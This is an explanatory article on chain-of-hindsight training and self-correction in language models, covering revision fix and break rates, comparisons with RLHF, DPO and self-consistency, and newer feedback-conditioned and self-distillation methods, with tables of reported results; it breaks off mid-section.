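# Chain-of-Hindsight Training and Self-Correction in Language Models

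## What does it mean to improve an answer after it has been written?

Chain-of-hindsight training and self-correction are two methods for improving the answers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both start with an existing answer and a judgment of how good it is. In chain-of-hindsight training (CoH), developers put several answers to one prompt in a sequence, label them with feedback such as "Bad" or "Good", and train the model on the whole sequence. In self-correction, the model reviews its own answer and writes a second version. Neither method is certain to help, and a changed answer can be worse than the original. Much of the research on self-correction is about how often this happens.

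### How a language model writes and how it learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, writes the probability of a text of T tokens as the product of these steps:

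P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is its answer. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The model cannot go back and delete a token, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. An early mistake therefore stays in the answer, and the model can deal with it only by writing more.

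A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from the same base, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped.

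This further training is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect texts that they want the model to reproduce and raise the probability of those texts token by token. Preference data records which of several answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers usually train on it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The company hired 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how much a person would like the answer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000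 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to favour answers with higher scores. The contractors preferred the output of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it beside supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem.

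Ordinary SFT trains a model only on texts to imitate, while RLHF also provides information about which answers to avoid. Chain of hindsight tries to bring some of that negative information into SFT by keeping labeled bad answers in the training text.

### Changing the model and changing the answer

Researchers use "post-hoc" for two different things. The first is training on judgments of past answers, as in RLHF and chain of hindsight, which is post-hoc because the judgment follows the answer. This training changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts and extends to prompts that nobody has judged. It aims to make the model's future first answers better without making the user wait longer.

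Revision at the time of use does not change the model's weights. The model receives the prompt again with its first answer, and often a critique that points out what is wrong, then writes a revised answer. Nothing carries over to the next user, and each revision requires generating more text. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use "post-hoc correction" only for this second sense in their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They distinguish it from correction during generation, in which the model receives feedback on individual reasoning steps before the answer is complete. A system can combine both kinds of improvement, since developers can train a model to revise better.

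The survey breaks self-correction into a first answer, feedback and refinement, though some methods skip the feedback and ask for a new version straight away. What matters most for reading the evidence is where the feedback comes from:

- **Intrinsic self-correction.** The model has only its own judgment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined this setting, on the ground that good outside feedback is often unavailable.
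- **Externally informed self-correction.** Something outside the model supplies information about the answer: a program that runs the code, a search engine, a person, another model.
- **Specially trained self-correction.** Developers fine-tune a model to write critiques or revisions, so that the help arrives beforehand, through the training data.

A model that repairs its code after reading an error message has shown that it can use the message, but not that it could have found the fault unaided. Kamoi and colleagues found that earlier papers often failed to say which of these abilities they were testing.

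### What a revision can do to accuracy

One way to measure the effect of revision is to give a model questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong before and after it revises. Each question then falls into one of four groups: wrong to right, right to wrong, right to right, or wrong to wrong. Only the first two change the score. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), Zhe Yang and colleagues reduced these four outcomes to two abilities, keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones.

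Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate f is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong. Revision keeps a fraction 1 − b of the right answers and gains a fraction f of the wrong ones:

accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f = p + (1 − p)f − pb

The change is positive when (1 − p)f is larger than pb, which is the same as

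f / b > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right first answers for each wrong one, and it rises steeply as accuracy increases. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a break rate above one in nineteen lowers accuracy even if every wrong answer is fixed.

Suppose that a reviser fixes 25% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. On 1,000 questions, a model with a first accuracy of 80% has 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones. Revision fixes 50 and breaks 40, so accuracy rises to 81%. A model that starts at 95% has 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. Revision fixes 12.5 on average and breaks 47.5, so accuracy falls to 91.5%. This reviser improves accuracy only when the model's first accuracy is below about 83%.

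Something similar happens with real models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked intrinsic revision in 29 models with downloadable weights. In two of the cases, a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered school maths problems from GSM8K, and a larger version answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
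|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong to wrong | 708 | 227 |
| First accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected wrong answers at the same rate. The larger model changed right answers to wrong ones less than a third as often as the smaller model, but it still lost accuracy because it started with over eight right answers for each wrong one. If it had spoiled right answers as often as the smaller model did, its accuracy would have fallen by about 13 points. The models did different tasks, so the table doesn't show which one revises better. The 17.4% also doesn't show whether a better first prompt would have improved the smaller model's answers.

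The same pattern can appear within a single test. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, reports that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models without extended reasoning. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions, where most first answers were right, and 1.1% on hard ones.

Accuracy before and after revision can hide nearly all of the answers that revision fixes and breaks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, but 12.75% of all answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Older papers often give only the totals. Reitich re-examined a 2023 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183,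 and showed that revision could have broken anywhere from 8 to 17 answers. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The two rates depend on the model, the task and the prompt, so rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. They may also vary with p. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, in one case, a weaker model corrected a larger share of its errors than a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper, since 62% of the errors of GPT-3.5, an old model, were calculation slips, against 22% of DeepSeek's. If that held generally, strong models would gain less from self-correction because they would have fewer errors to fix and would fix a smaller share of them. Stav and colleagues' counts do not fit this pattern well. On the same BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview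 started at 84% accuracy and fixed a quarter of its errors, while Mistral Large started at about 28% and fixed an eighth.

The same arithmetic applies to further rounds of revision. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang and colleagues analyzed repeated revision on a single question when the model sees only its latest answer each time, so the chances of fixing a wrong answer (f) and breaking a right one (b) stay constant. The probability of a right answer then settles at f / (f + b), wherever it began. For the reviser in the example, that is 83%, the same as the turning point, so a model that starts at 80% would rise slightly to that level and one that starts at 95% would fall to it.

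### The other way to spend the computing budget

Revising an answer once with a separate critique takes three calls to the model: one for the first answer, one for the critique and one for the revised answer. The same three calls could produce three independent answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several independent answers to the same prompt, with randomly varied reasoning, and selects the most common final answer. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

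Kamoi and colleagues do not count self-consistency as self-correction, because it does not revise any answer. They treat it as a baseline that self-correction should beat. Self-consistency picks the most common of several sampled answers, so it suits a number or a multiple-choice letter far better than an essay, where answers rarely match. It can also discard a right answer when most of the samples share an error.

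Results for recent models conflict on whether a fixed budget is better spent revising one answer or sampling several independently. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on competition maths, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. For the same number of solutions, independent sampling with a vote did better, apparently mainly because a model that can see its earlier solution explores less and sometimes copies it. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that step-by-step refinement did better in 43 of 45 comparisons.

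The two studies controlled for different things. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, but their models reasoned much more briefly when revising, so revision also used less compute. Sharma and Chopra matched the token budget and capped each attempt at 4,096 tokens. That cap is tight for a hard competition problem, and a refining model could continue unfinished work, while an independent attempt had to start over. Their largest gap, 76.7% against 30.0% for one Qwen3 model on a 30-question maths exam, may be due more to the cap than to error correction.

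### Why was the first answer not the right one?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model capable of intrinsic self-correction doesn't "simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt." The model revises its answer with the same weights and no new facts, so if it can recognise the right answer when revising, it already had that knowledge when it wrote the first one.

One possible reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is plainly true for some tasks, such as satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a choice can take a long search, but checking one takes a single reading of the formula. Stav and colleagues found that revision turned a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of SAT problems for any of their five models, compared with up to 13.25% on their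 tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge. They caution that SAT is only one benchmark. Many questions also have no such quick check, and verifying a claim about history or a chain of legal reasoning may take the same knowledge as producing it.

A second attempt may improve on the first for two other reasons. The first answer may have been an unlucky sample, in which case a second attempt would often do better, but so would a vote among fresh attempts, which requires no self-criticism. Or having the finished answer may help, because a model that writes in one direction commits to its opening before it has worked out the end, and on a second pass it can read both.

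Huang and colleagues, by contrast, argued that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give about the best answer it can on the first try. Asking it to review that answer, they argued, adds text to the prompt that can lead it to a worse one.

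## How does chain-of-hindsight training work, and how well did it do?

Chain of hindsight (CoH) belongs to a family of training methods that keep and relabel failed attempts. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

### Earlier ways of learning from failed attempts

In many reinforcement learning tasks, the program gets a reward only when it reaches a distant goal. An untrained program acting at random almost never gets there, so it has little to learn from. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by changing the goal after the attempt. If a robot arm is supposed to push a puck to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle, the failed attempt still demonstrates how to push a puck to the middle.

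*Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes the procedure. For each step, the program records the goal g and (s, a, r, s′), which are its state, its action, the reward and the next state. Hindsight experience replay then adds copies of these records that replace g with a state the program reached later in the same attempt. Some copies earn a reward under the new goal, so the training data contain successes as well as failures. *ARCHER* (2018) credits this balance with overcoming the shortage of rewards. The program has to take the goal as an input so that it pushes the puck to the middle only when asked to.

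Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a score where hindsight experience replay uses a goal. It treats a recorded game as a sequence of returns, states and actions, where the return at step t is the total reward from there to the end:

R_t = r_t + r_t₊₁ + … + r_T

The model learns to predict each action from what comes before it, including the return. To get good play, the user enters a high return at the start, and the model produces the kind of actions that went with high returns in the recordings. Badly played games are still useful for training because they show the model which actions go with low returns.

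Conditional SFT does the same with text. Developers put a label such as "Good" or "Bad" before each answer and train the model to reproduce the answer y from the prompt and the label:

L = − Σ log p(y_t | prompt, label, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

When the model is in use, the software always supplies the good label.

Hindsight instruction relabelling (Zhang et al., 2023) is closer to the robot example. The model attempts an instruction, and if it fails, the developers rewrite the instruction to fit its output. For example, a wrong answer to a sum becomes a correct response to a request for a wrong answer. The model then trains on the rewritten instruction and its own answer, as in SFT.

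In both of these text methods, each training example contains a single answer. CoH puts several answers to the same prompt into one example, so the model learns to predict later answers with the earlier ones in its context.

### Building a training sequence

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) starts with prompts for which people have already compared two answers. A template turns each rating into words, such as "Good" and "Bad". A script joins the prompt, the labels and the answers into one text, and the model trains on it by next-token prediction.

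Suppose that people compared two answers to the prompt "Explain neural networks to a 6-year-old" and preferred the simpler one. One of the resulting sequences would be:

| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain neural networks to a 6-year-old. | No |
| Feedback | Bad: | No |
| Worse answer | A neural network is a set of weighted functions fitted by gradient descent. | Yes |
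| Feedback | Good: | No |
| Better answer | It is a computer program that learns from lots of examples, the way you learned what a dog is by seeing many dogs. | Yes |

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every token xᵢ that is not feedback

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. The labels add nothing, so the model does not learn to write "Good" or "Bad" itself. It still reads them before it predicts the answer, so they affect the prediction. Taken literally, the formula would also count the prompt, but the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) describes the loss as covering only the tokens of the model's outputs.

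The paper is less clear about whether the worse answer counts toward the training loss. The formula includes it, but the paper also mentions averaging over the last answer, which would exclude the worse answer whenever it came first. The instructions that Liu and colleagues released with their code support the formula. They describe a variant that uses feedback as input without "predicting sequence of outputs", which implies that the standard method does predict the whole sequence. A CoH model therefore learns to write both good and bad answers, with only the labels to distinguish them.

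By default, the released script builds four kinds of sequence: a good answer alone, a bad answer alone, a good answer followed by a bad one, and a bad answer followed by a good one. Training on only the good answers is SFT with a label added, and training on good and bad answers separately is conditional SFT. CoH adds the sequences that contain both a good and a bad answer.

Joining the two answers in one training example lets the model compare them directly. Both respond to the same prompt, so the topic cannot explain why one is labeled "Good" and the other "Bad". In conditional SFT, the two answers are in separate examples, so the model has to learn the difference from averages over many prompts.

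Putting the answers together also creates a problem, because two answers to one prompt often share names, phrases and even whole sentences. The model can lower its loss on the second answer by copying from the first, without learning what makes either one good. To make copying less reliable, Liu and colleagues randomly hide between 0% and 5% of the earlier tokens during training, or at most ten tokens out of 200.

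They also guard against overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and loses some of its general ability. Alongside the feedback sequences, they train the model on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining and add the loss on that text to the total. The example command in the released code takes this text from C4, a large collection of web pages.

### First answers, or corrections?

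When someone uses a CoH model, the software adds a cue such as "Good" to the prompt, and the model writes one answer. In the chat example from the released code, the cue is "An helpful answer:". The user does not give the model a bad answer to improve, so CoH is a way to improve first answers.

Chain-of-hindsight training may not teach a model to correct a draft. Only one of the four kinds of training sequence, a bad answer followed by a good one, resembles revision. Even there, the good answer is usually a new attempt at the prompt, not an edit of the bad one, so a model could learn to write it without identifying what was wrong with the bad answer.

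The paper's abstract describes the model as learning to identify and correct errors, but the main experiments compare first answers. A small test in an appendix comes closer to testing revision. Liu and colleagues asked for a summary, then twice asked for a better one than the last. The CoH model's later summaries improved on its first, while those of a model trained with RLHF did not.

This is some evidence that a CoH model can respond to a request for improvement. However, CoH training had often shown the model a good answer after a bad one, and RLHF had not, so the CoH model may have done better because it was trained on this format. A better average score also doesn't show how many good summaries became worse. Measuring correction would require drafts of known quality, a count of how many the model fixed and how many it made worse, and a comparison with fresh answers from the same model.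 Later researchers have trained models directly on revision.

### What the original experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and models from Meta's OPT series, all of which predate ChatGPT. The feedback came from three collections of human comparisons: answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project, replies from Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) conversations, and summaries.

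The study compared CoH with the base model, SFT on good answers, conditional SFT, SFT with a penalty on bad answers, and RLHF. For the human evaluation, 75 raters compared pairs of outputs and could call a tie. The table shows how CoH did against RLHF and against a version of CoH trained without language feedback.

| CoH compared with | CoH preferred | Other preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, summaries | 45.3% | 30.8% | 23.9% |
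| RLHF, dialogue | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.7% |
| CoH without language feedback | 15.1% | 10.6% | 74.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred CoH to RLHF about 60% of the time on summaries and 61% on dialogue. That is a clear lead over this RLHF model, but Liu and colleagues trained the model themselves. RLHF is hard to tune, so a weak baseline could account for some of the difference.

The case for the language feedback is much weaker. Raters saw no difference in almost three-quarters of the comparisons, and the paper reports the rest as 15.1% against 10.6% in its table but 14.1% against 11.6% in its text. If the comparisons were independent, it would take about 500 of them for the gap in the table to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, and about 1,600 for the gap in the text. Liu and colleagues also reported in a March 2023 note in the released code that they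 had simplified their templates and kept similar performance, which suggests that the exact wording matters little.

Small models did slightly worse with CoH than with SFT, and CoH outperformed SFT only in larger models. One likely reason is that CoH relies on the model already understanding the labels. A small model may not connect "Good" and "Bad" with the differences between two answers, in which case it spends part of its training imitating bad answers for no benefit.

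One of the dialogue measures was classification accuracy, which tests whether a model can tell which of two replies people preferred. A model can do this without being able to write a reply as good as the preferred one, so the human comparisons are better evidence of whether CoH improves the replies a model writes.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) used CoH as one of the baselines for their method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). They trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on the HH conversations and scored its replies with a reward model not used in training. They also measured BLEU, which counts how much of a reply's wording matches a reference reply. In a second version of the data, each prompt had a third reply, written by ChatGPT.

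The table includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Reward, original pairs | BLEU, original pairs | Reward, with ChatGPT replies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.9 | 13.1 | – |
| CoH | 45.0 | 24.1 | 55.6 |
| SFT on the best reply | 48.8 | 21.8 | 63.8 |
| RLHF | 48.9 | 21.2 | 58.7 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 22.6 | 64.1 |
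| PRO | 55.4 | 21.5 | 68.0 |

CoH improved on the untrained model, but the reward model gave it the lowest score of the trained models. It had the highest BLEU score on the original pairs, which means its replies were closest in wording to the reference replies. The comparison with SFT is the most damaging, because SFT doesn't use the worse replies. Adding good replies from ChatGPT helped both methods but widened the gap between them from under 4 points to over 8.

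Most of the gap on the original pairs came from the harmlessness data, where CoH scored 45.5, compared with 56.0 for SFT and 51.2 for the model with no further training. On the three sets of helpfulness conversations, CoH was at most 2.4 points behind SFT. This may be because the rejected replies in the harmlessness data are often harmful, and a model that learns to write them under the label "Bad" may also write some of them under "Good".

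These results don't settle how good CoH can be. Song and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they used a reward model for scoring. Their model was also fairly small, and Liu and colleagues had already found that CoH does less well in small models. Even so, RLHF barely beat SFT in this test, 48.9 to 48.8, which adds to the suspicion that an RLHF baseline built in 2023 could be easy to beat.

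A second test concerns the problem of imitating bad answers. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained models on 1,317 answers with written judgments of their strengths and weaknesses. They group CoH and hindsight instruction relabelling as "Hindsight". Their Hindsight baseline learns to produce one answer from the prompt and a judgment of that answer, so it tests CoH's conditioning on feedback without its joined pairs of answers.

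The results depended heavily on the starting model. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Hindsight training raised the win rate of the base version of LLaMA-2-13B from 1.9% to 10.2%. It lowered the win rate of the chat version, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, from 81.1% to 36.7%.

Xu and colleagues blame the bad answers, since training on them makes the model more likely to write them. Two of their other baselines fit this explanation. The chat model fell to 33.2% when trained to write the original answers followed by the judgments, but stayed at 79.3% when trained on improved versions of the answers. So the damage came from imitating the original answers, and putting a judgment in front of them did little to prevent it. The method did better on the narrow task of summarisation, where it raised the base model's score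 for word overlap with reference summaries from 12.9 to 38.3.

Xu and colleagues' own method uses the judgments to find which words to discourage. It compares the probability the model gives each word of a bad answer after the real, negative judgment with the probability after a fake, positive one. Words that are much more likely after the negative judgment are probably the faulty ones, and training makes them less likely. The chat model's share of wins rose to 90.7%. The researchers were again testing their own method, but the result shows that the same bad answers could help when training pushed the model away from parts of them.

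### Why direct preference optimisation became the usual choice

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023, three months after the first version of the CoH paper. It uses the same data as CoH, a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It does not put them into one text or add any labels. It compares the model in training, π, with a fixed copy from before training, π₀:

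L = − log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

The first logarithm in the brackets measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. β scales the difference between them, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so the difference is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

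The formula comes from RLHF. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) explains that DPO writes the reward for an answer in terms of the two copies of the model:

r(x, y) = β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The language model then serves as the reward model. In theory, DPO has the same optimal solution as RLHF, but limited model capacity and imperfect training often prevent DPO from reaching it.

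DPO differs from CoH mainly in how it treats the rejected answer. CoH makes that answer more likely after the label "Bad" and relies on the model not producing it after "Good". DPO makes it less likely relative to the preferred answer, and no label is needed in the prompt when the model is used. Because the DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, it can fall while both become less likely.

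Song and colleagues found some support for learning from bad answers in this way. Their method, PRO, trains the model to rank better answers above worse ones, as DPO does. When they expanded each ranking to four replies, training worked better if the two added replies came from Curie, a weak model, and the stronger Alpaca than if both came from Alpaca. They think the greater variety helped the model learn what to avoid.

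DPO was also simpler than RLHF because developers did not have to train a separate reward model, generate new answers during training or run a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* attributes DPO's rise to the complexity and instability of RLHF. CoH was similarly simple, so simplicity explains why developers moved away from RLHF better than it explains why they chose DPO over CoH. DPO's mathematical link to RLHF and its better results are more likely reasons for that choice. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) tested reinforcement learning alongside DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO.

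*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey mainly about image generators, lists four weaknesses of DPO. It can overfit to a fixed set of preferences, is sensitive to settings, needs a second copy of the model and works only with pairs. Among the variants that address these weaknesses, ORPO works without the second copy, and KTO needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable, the same information that conditional SFT uses. For the Zephyr model, *KTO* (2024) reports an average score across six benchmarks of 35.9 after SFT, 36.1 after adding DPO and 39.9 after adding KTO.

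Newer results also show that DPO's benefit depends on the training before it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used the HH data to train an instruction-following Qwen model and an instruction-following Gemma model, then compared each with its original version. DPO alone made no clear difference. Excluding ties, the trained Qwen model won 46.9% of comparisons and the trained Gemma model won 47.1%. SFT alone reached 79.0% for Qwen and 50.1% for Gemma, and SFT followed by DPO reached 82.0% and 54.2%. Training directly on a reward after SFT raised Gemma to 75.9% but left Qwen at 73.8%, below its result with SFT alone.

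## Can feedback on one answer be trained into the next first answer?

Chain of hindsight trained models on answers that people had already compared, paired with short labels. Methods from 2025 and 2026 also train on an answer together with a judgment of it, but the answers are the model's own recent ones and the feedback is fuller, such as an error message or a written critique. A model with this feedback in its context usually writes a better second answer. Users want a good answer the first time, so these methods try to keep the improvement when the feedback is absent.

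### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

One approach is to train a model to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, call the result a feedback-conditional policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that chooses what to write). For a prompt x, an answer o and feedback c, the model should learn

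π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

Here π₀ is the model before training, and p(c | x, o) is the chance that a reviewer would give the answer that feedback. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a reviewer writes "correct and clear" on 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the answers that earn this comment, 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, are right. A model that has learned the formula will therefore be right 69% of the time when "correct and clear" comes before the prompt.

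Training doesn't require calculating these probabilities. It is ordinary SFT with the feedback placed before the prompt, much like conditional SFT but with free text instead of a fixed label. Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, write eight answers to each maths problem. For problems with both right and wrong answers, they kept one of each and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write feedback on them.

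In a second stage, the model answered prompts that began with praise, and GPT-5-nano reviewed the new answers. The model then trained on each answer paired with the feedback it actually received. If an answer written under "correct and clear" was wrong, it became an example of an answer that gets criticized, just as the robot's misplaced puck became an example of reaching a different goal.

The first stage raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from SFT on correct answers alone. The second stage raised it to 38.7%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4%. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano supplied both the written feedback and GRPO's scores, and the written feedback gave no clear advantage in accuracy.

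The model learned to separate good answers from bad ones. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, it scored 68.5% with praise before the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism, while the base model scored 63.8%. Training on wrong answers therefore doesn't have to worsen the answers a model gives after praise, although it seemed to in some of the earlier hindsight tests.

The reviewer praised shorter answers as concise, and training on those comments made the model's next answers shorter still. This feedback loop made training unstable until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

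### The same model as teacher and student

A feedback-conditional policy needs praise in every prompt. Self-distillation does not. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a version called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and a program or a person returns feedback f. The software then runs the same model over the same answer again, with f added to the context, and records the probability of every possible token at each position. The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training reduces the difference between them:

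L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)) over every token v, and it is zero when p and q match. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets because it could otherwise reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

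In an example from the paper, the prompt is a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The fix is to use `range(1, n)`, because Python's `range` excludes its end value. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the kind of change the feedback makes.

| Text so far | Possible next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher / student) |
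|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return list(` | `range` (written) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| `return list(range(1, n` | `+` (written) | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| `return list(range(1, n` | `)` (not written) | 0.04 | 0.85 | +3.1 |

Training makes `+` less likely at that point and `)` more likely, and barely changes the start of the line. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same credit or blame. It also gets no training signal when all the sampled answers fail, because none scores above the average, whereas SDPO can still use the error messages.

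The example also shows a weakness of SDPO, which has no separate check on the feedback. The original code did what the prompt asked, since the numbers from 1 to n include n. Training on that feedback would teach the model to leave n out the next time it sees this prompt.

### What a written critique adds

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether critiques improve first answers more than scores do. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. During training, the learner answered, read a critique and answered again. At test time, it had one attempt and no critique.

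The team tried two ways of using the critiques. Their form of self-distillation trains the model to write its second answer in response to the original prompt alone. The training signal depends on how far that answer's reward is above or below the average reward of the first attempts. The other method, feedback modelling, adds a training task in which the model predicts the critique of its answer.

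The table shows the accuracy of first answers. In Knights and Knaves, the solver has to work out which characters tell the truth and which lie.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
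| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Reinforcement learning on two successive attempts usually improved the first answer no more than training on one attempt did. The model could learn to use a critique without getting better at answering when it had none. Binary Matrix is a striking exception, where practice with critiques was almost enough by itself to teach the model to answer well on the first attempt.

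The new methods gained far more on puzzles than on maths. The training puzzles closely resembled the test puzzles, while the training and test maths problems came from different collections, so part of the difference may be due to how well the training transfers to less similar problems.

The team also replaced each critique with a sentence telling the model only whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content may have been knowledge the larger model had and the learner lacked. The experiment does not show how well the learner would have done with critiques from a model of its own size.

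### Feedback helps only a model that can use it

Through self-distillation, a model can learn only the changes that feedback makes to its predictions. If the model cannot use an error message, the teacher is no better than the student. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO on coding problems grew with model size, and that SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models they tested.

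The problem is more serious for agents, models that act through tools or code over many steps. An agent that changes a customer's order may get back only a line of data, with no comment on whether the change was wise. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained agents on such responses without rewards or success labels. Their method, SELF, combines self-distillation with the task of predicting what the environment will return after each action:

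L = 0.2 × L(prediction) + 1.0 × L(self-distillation)

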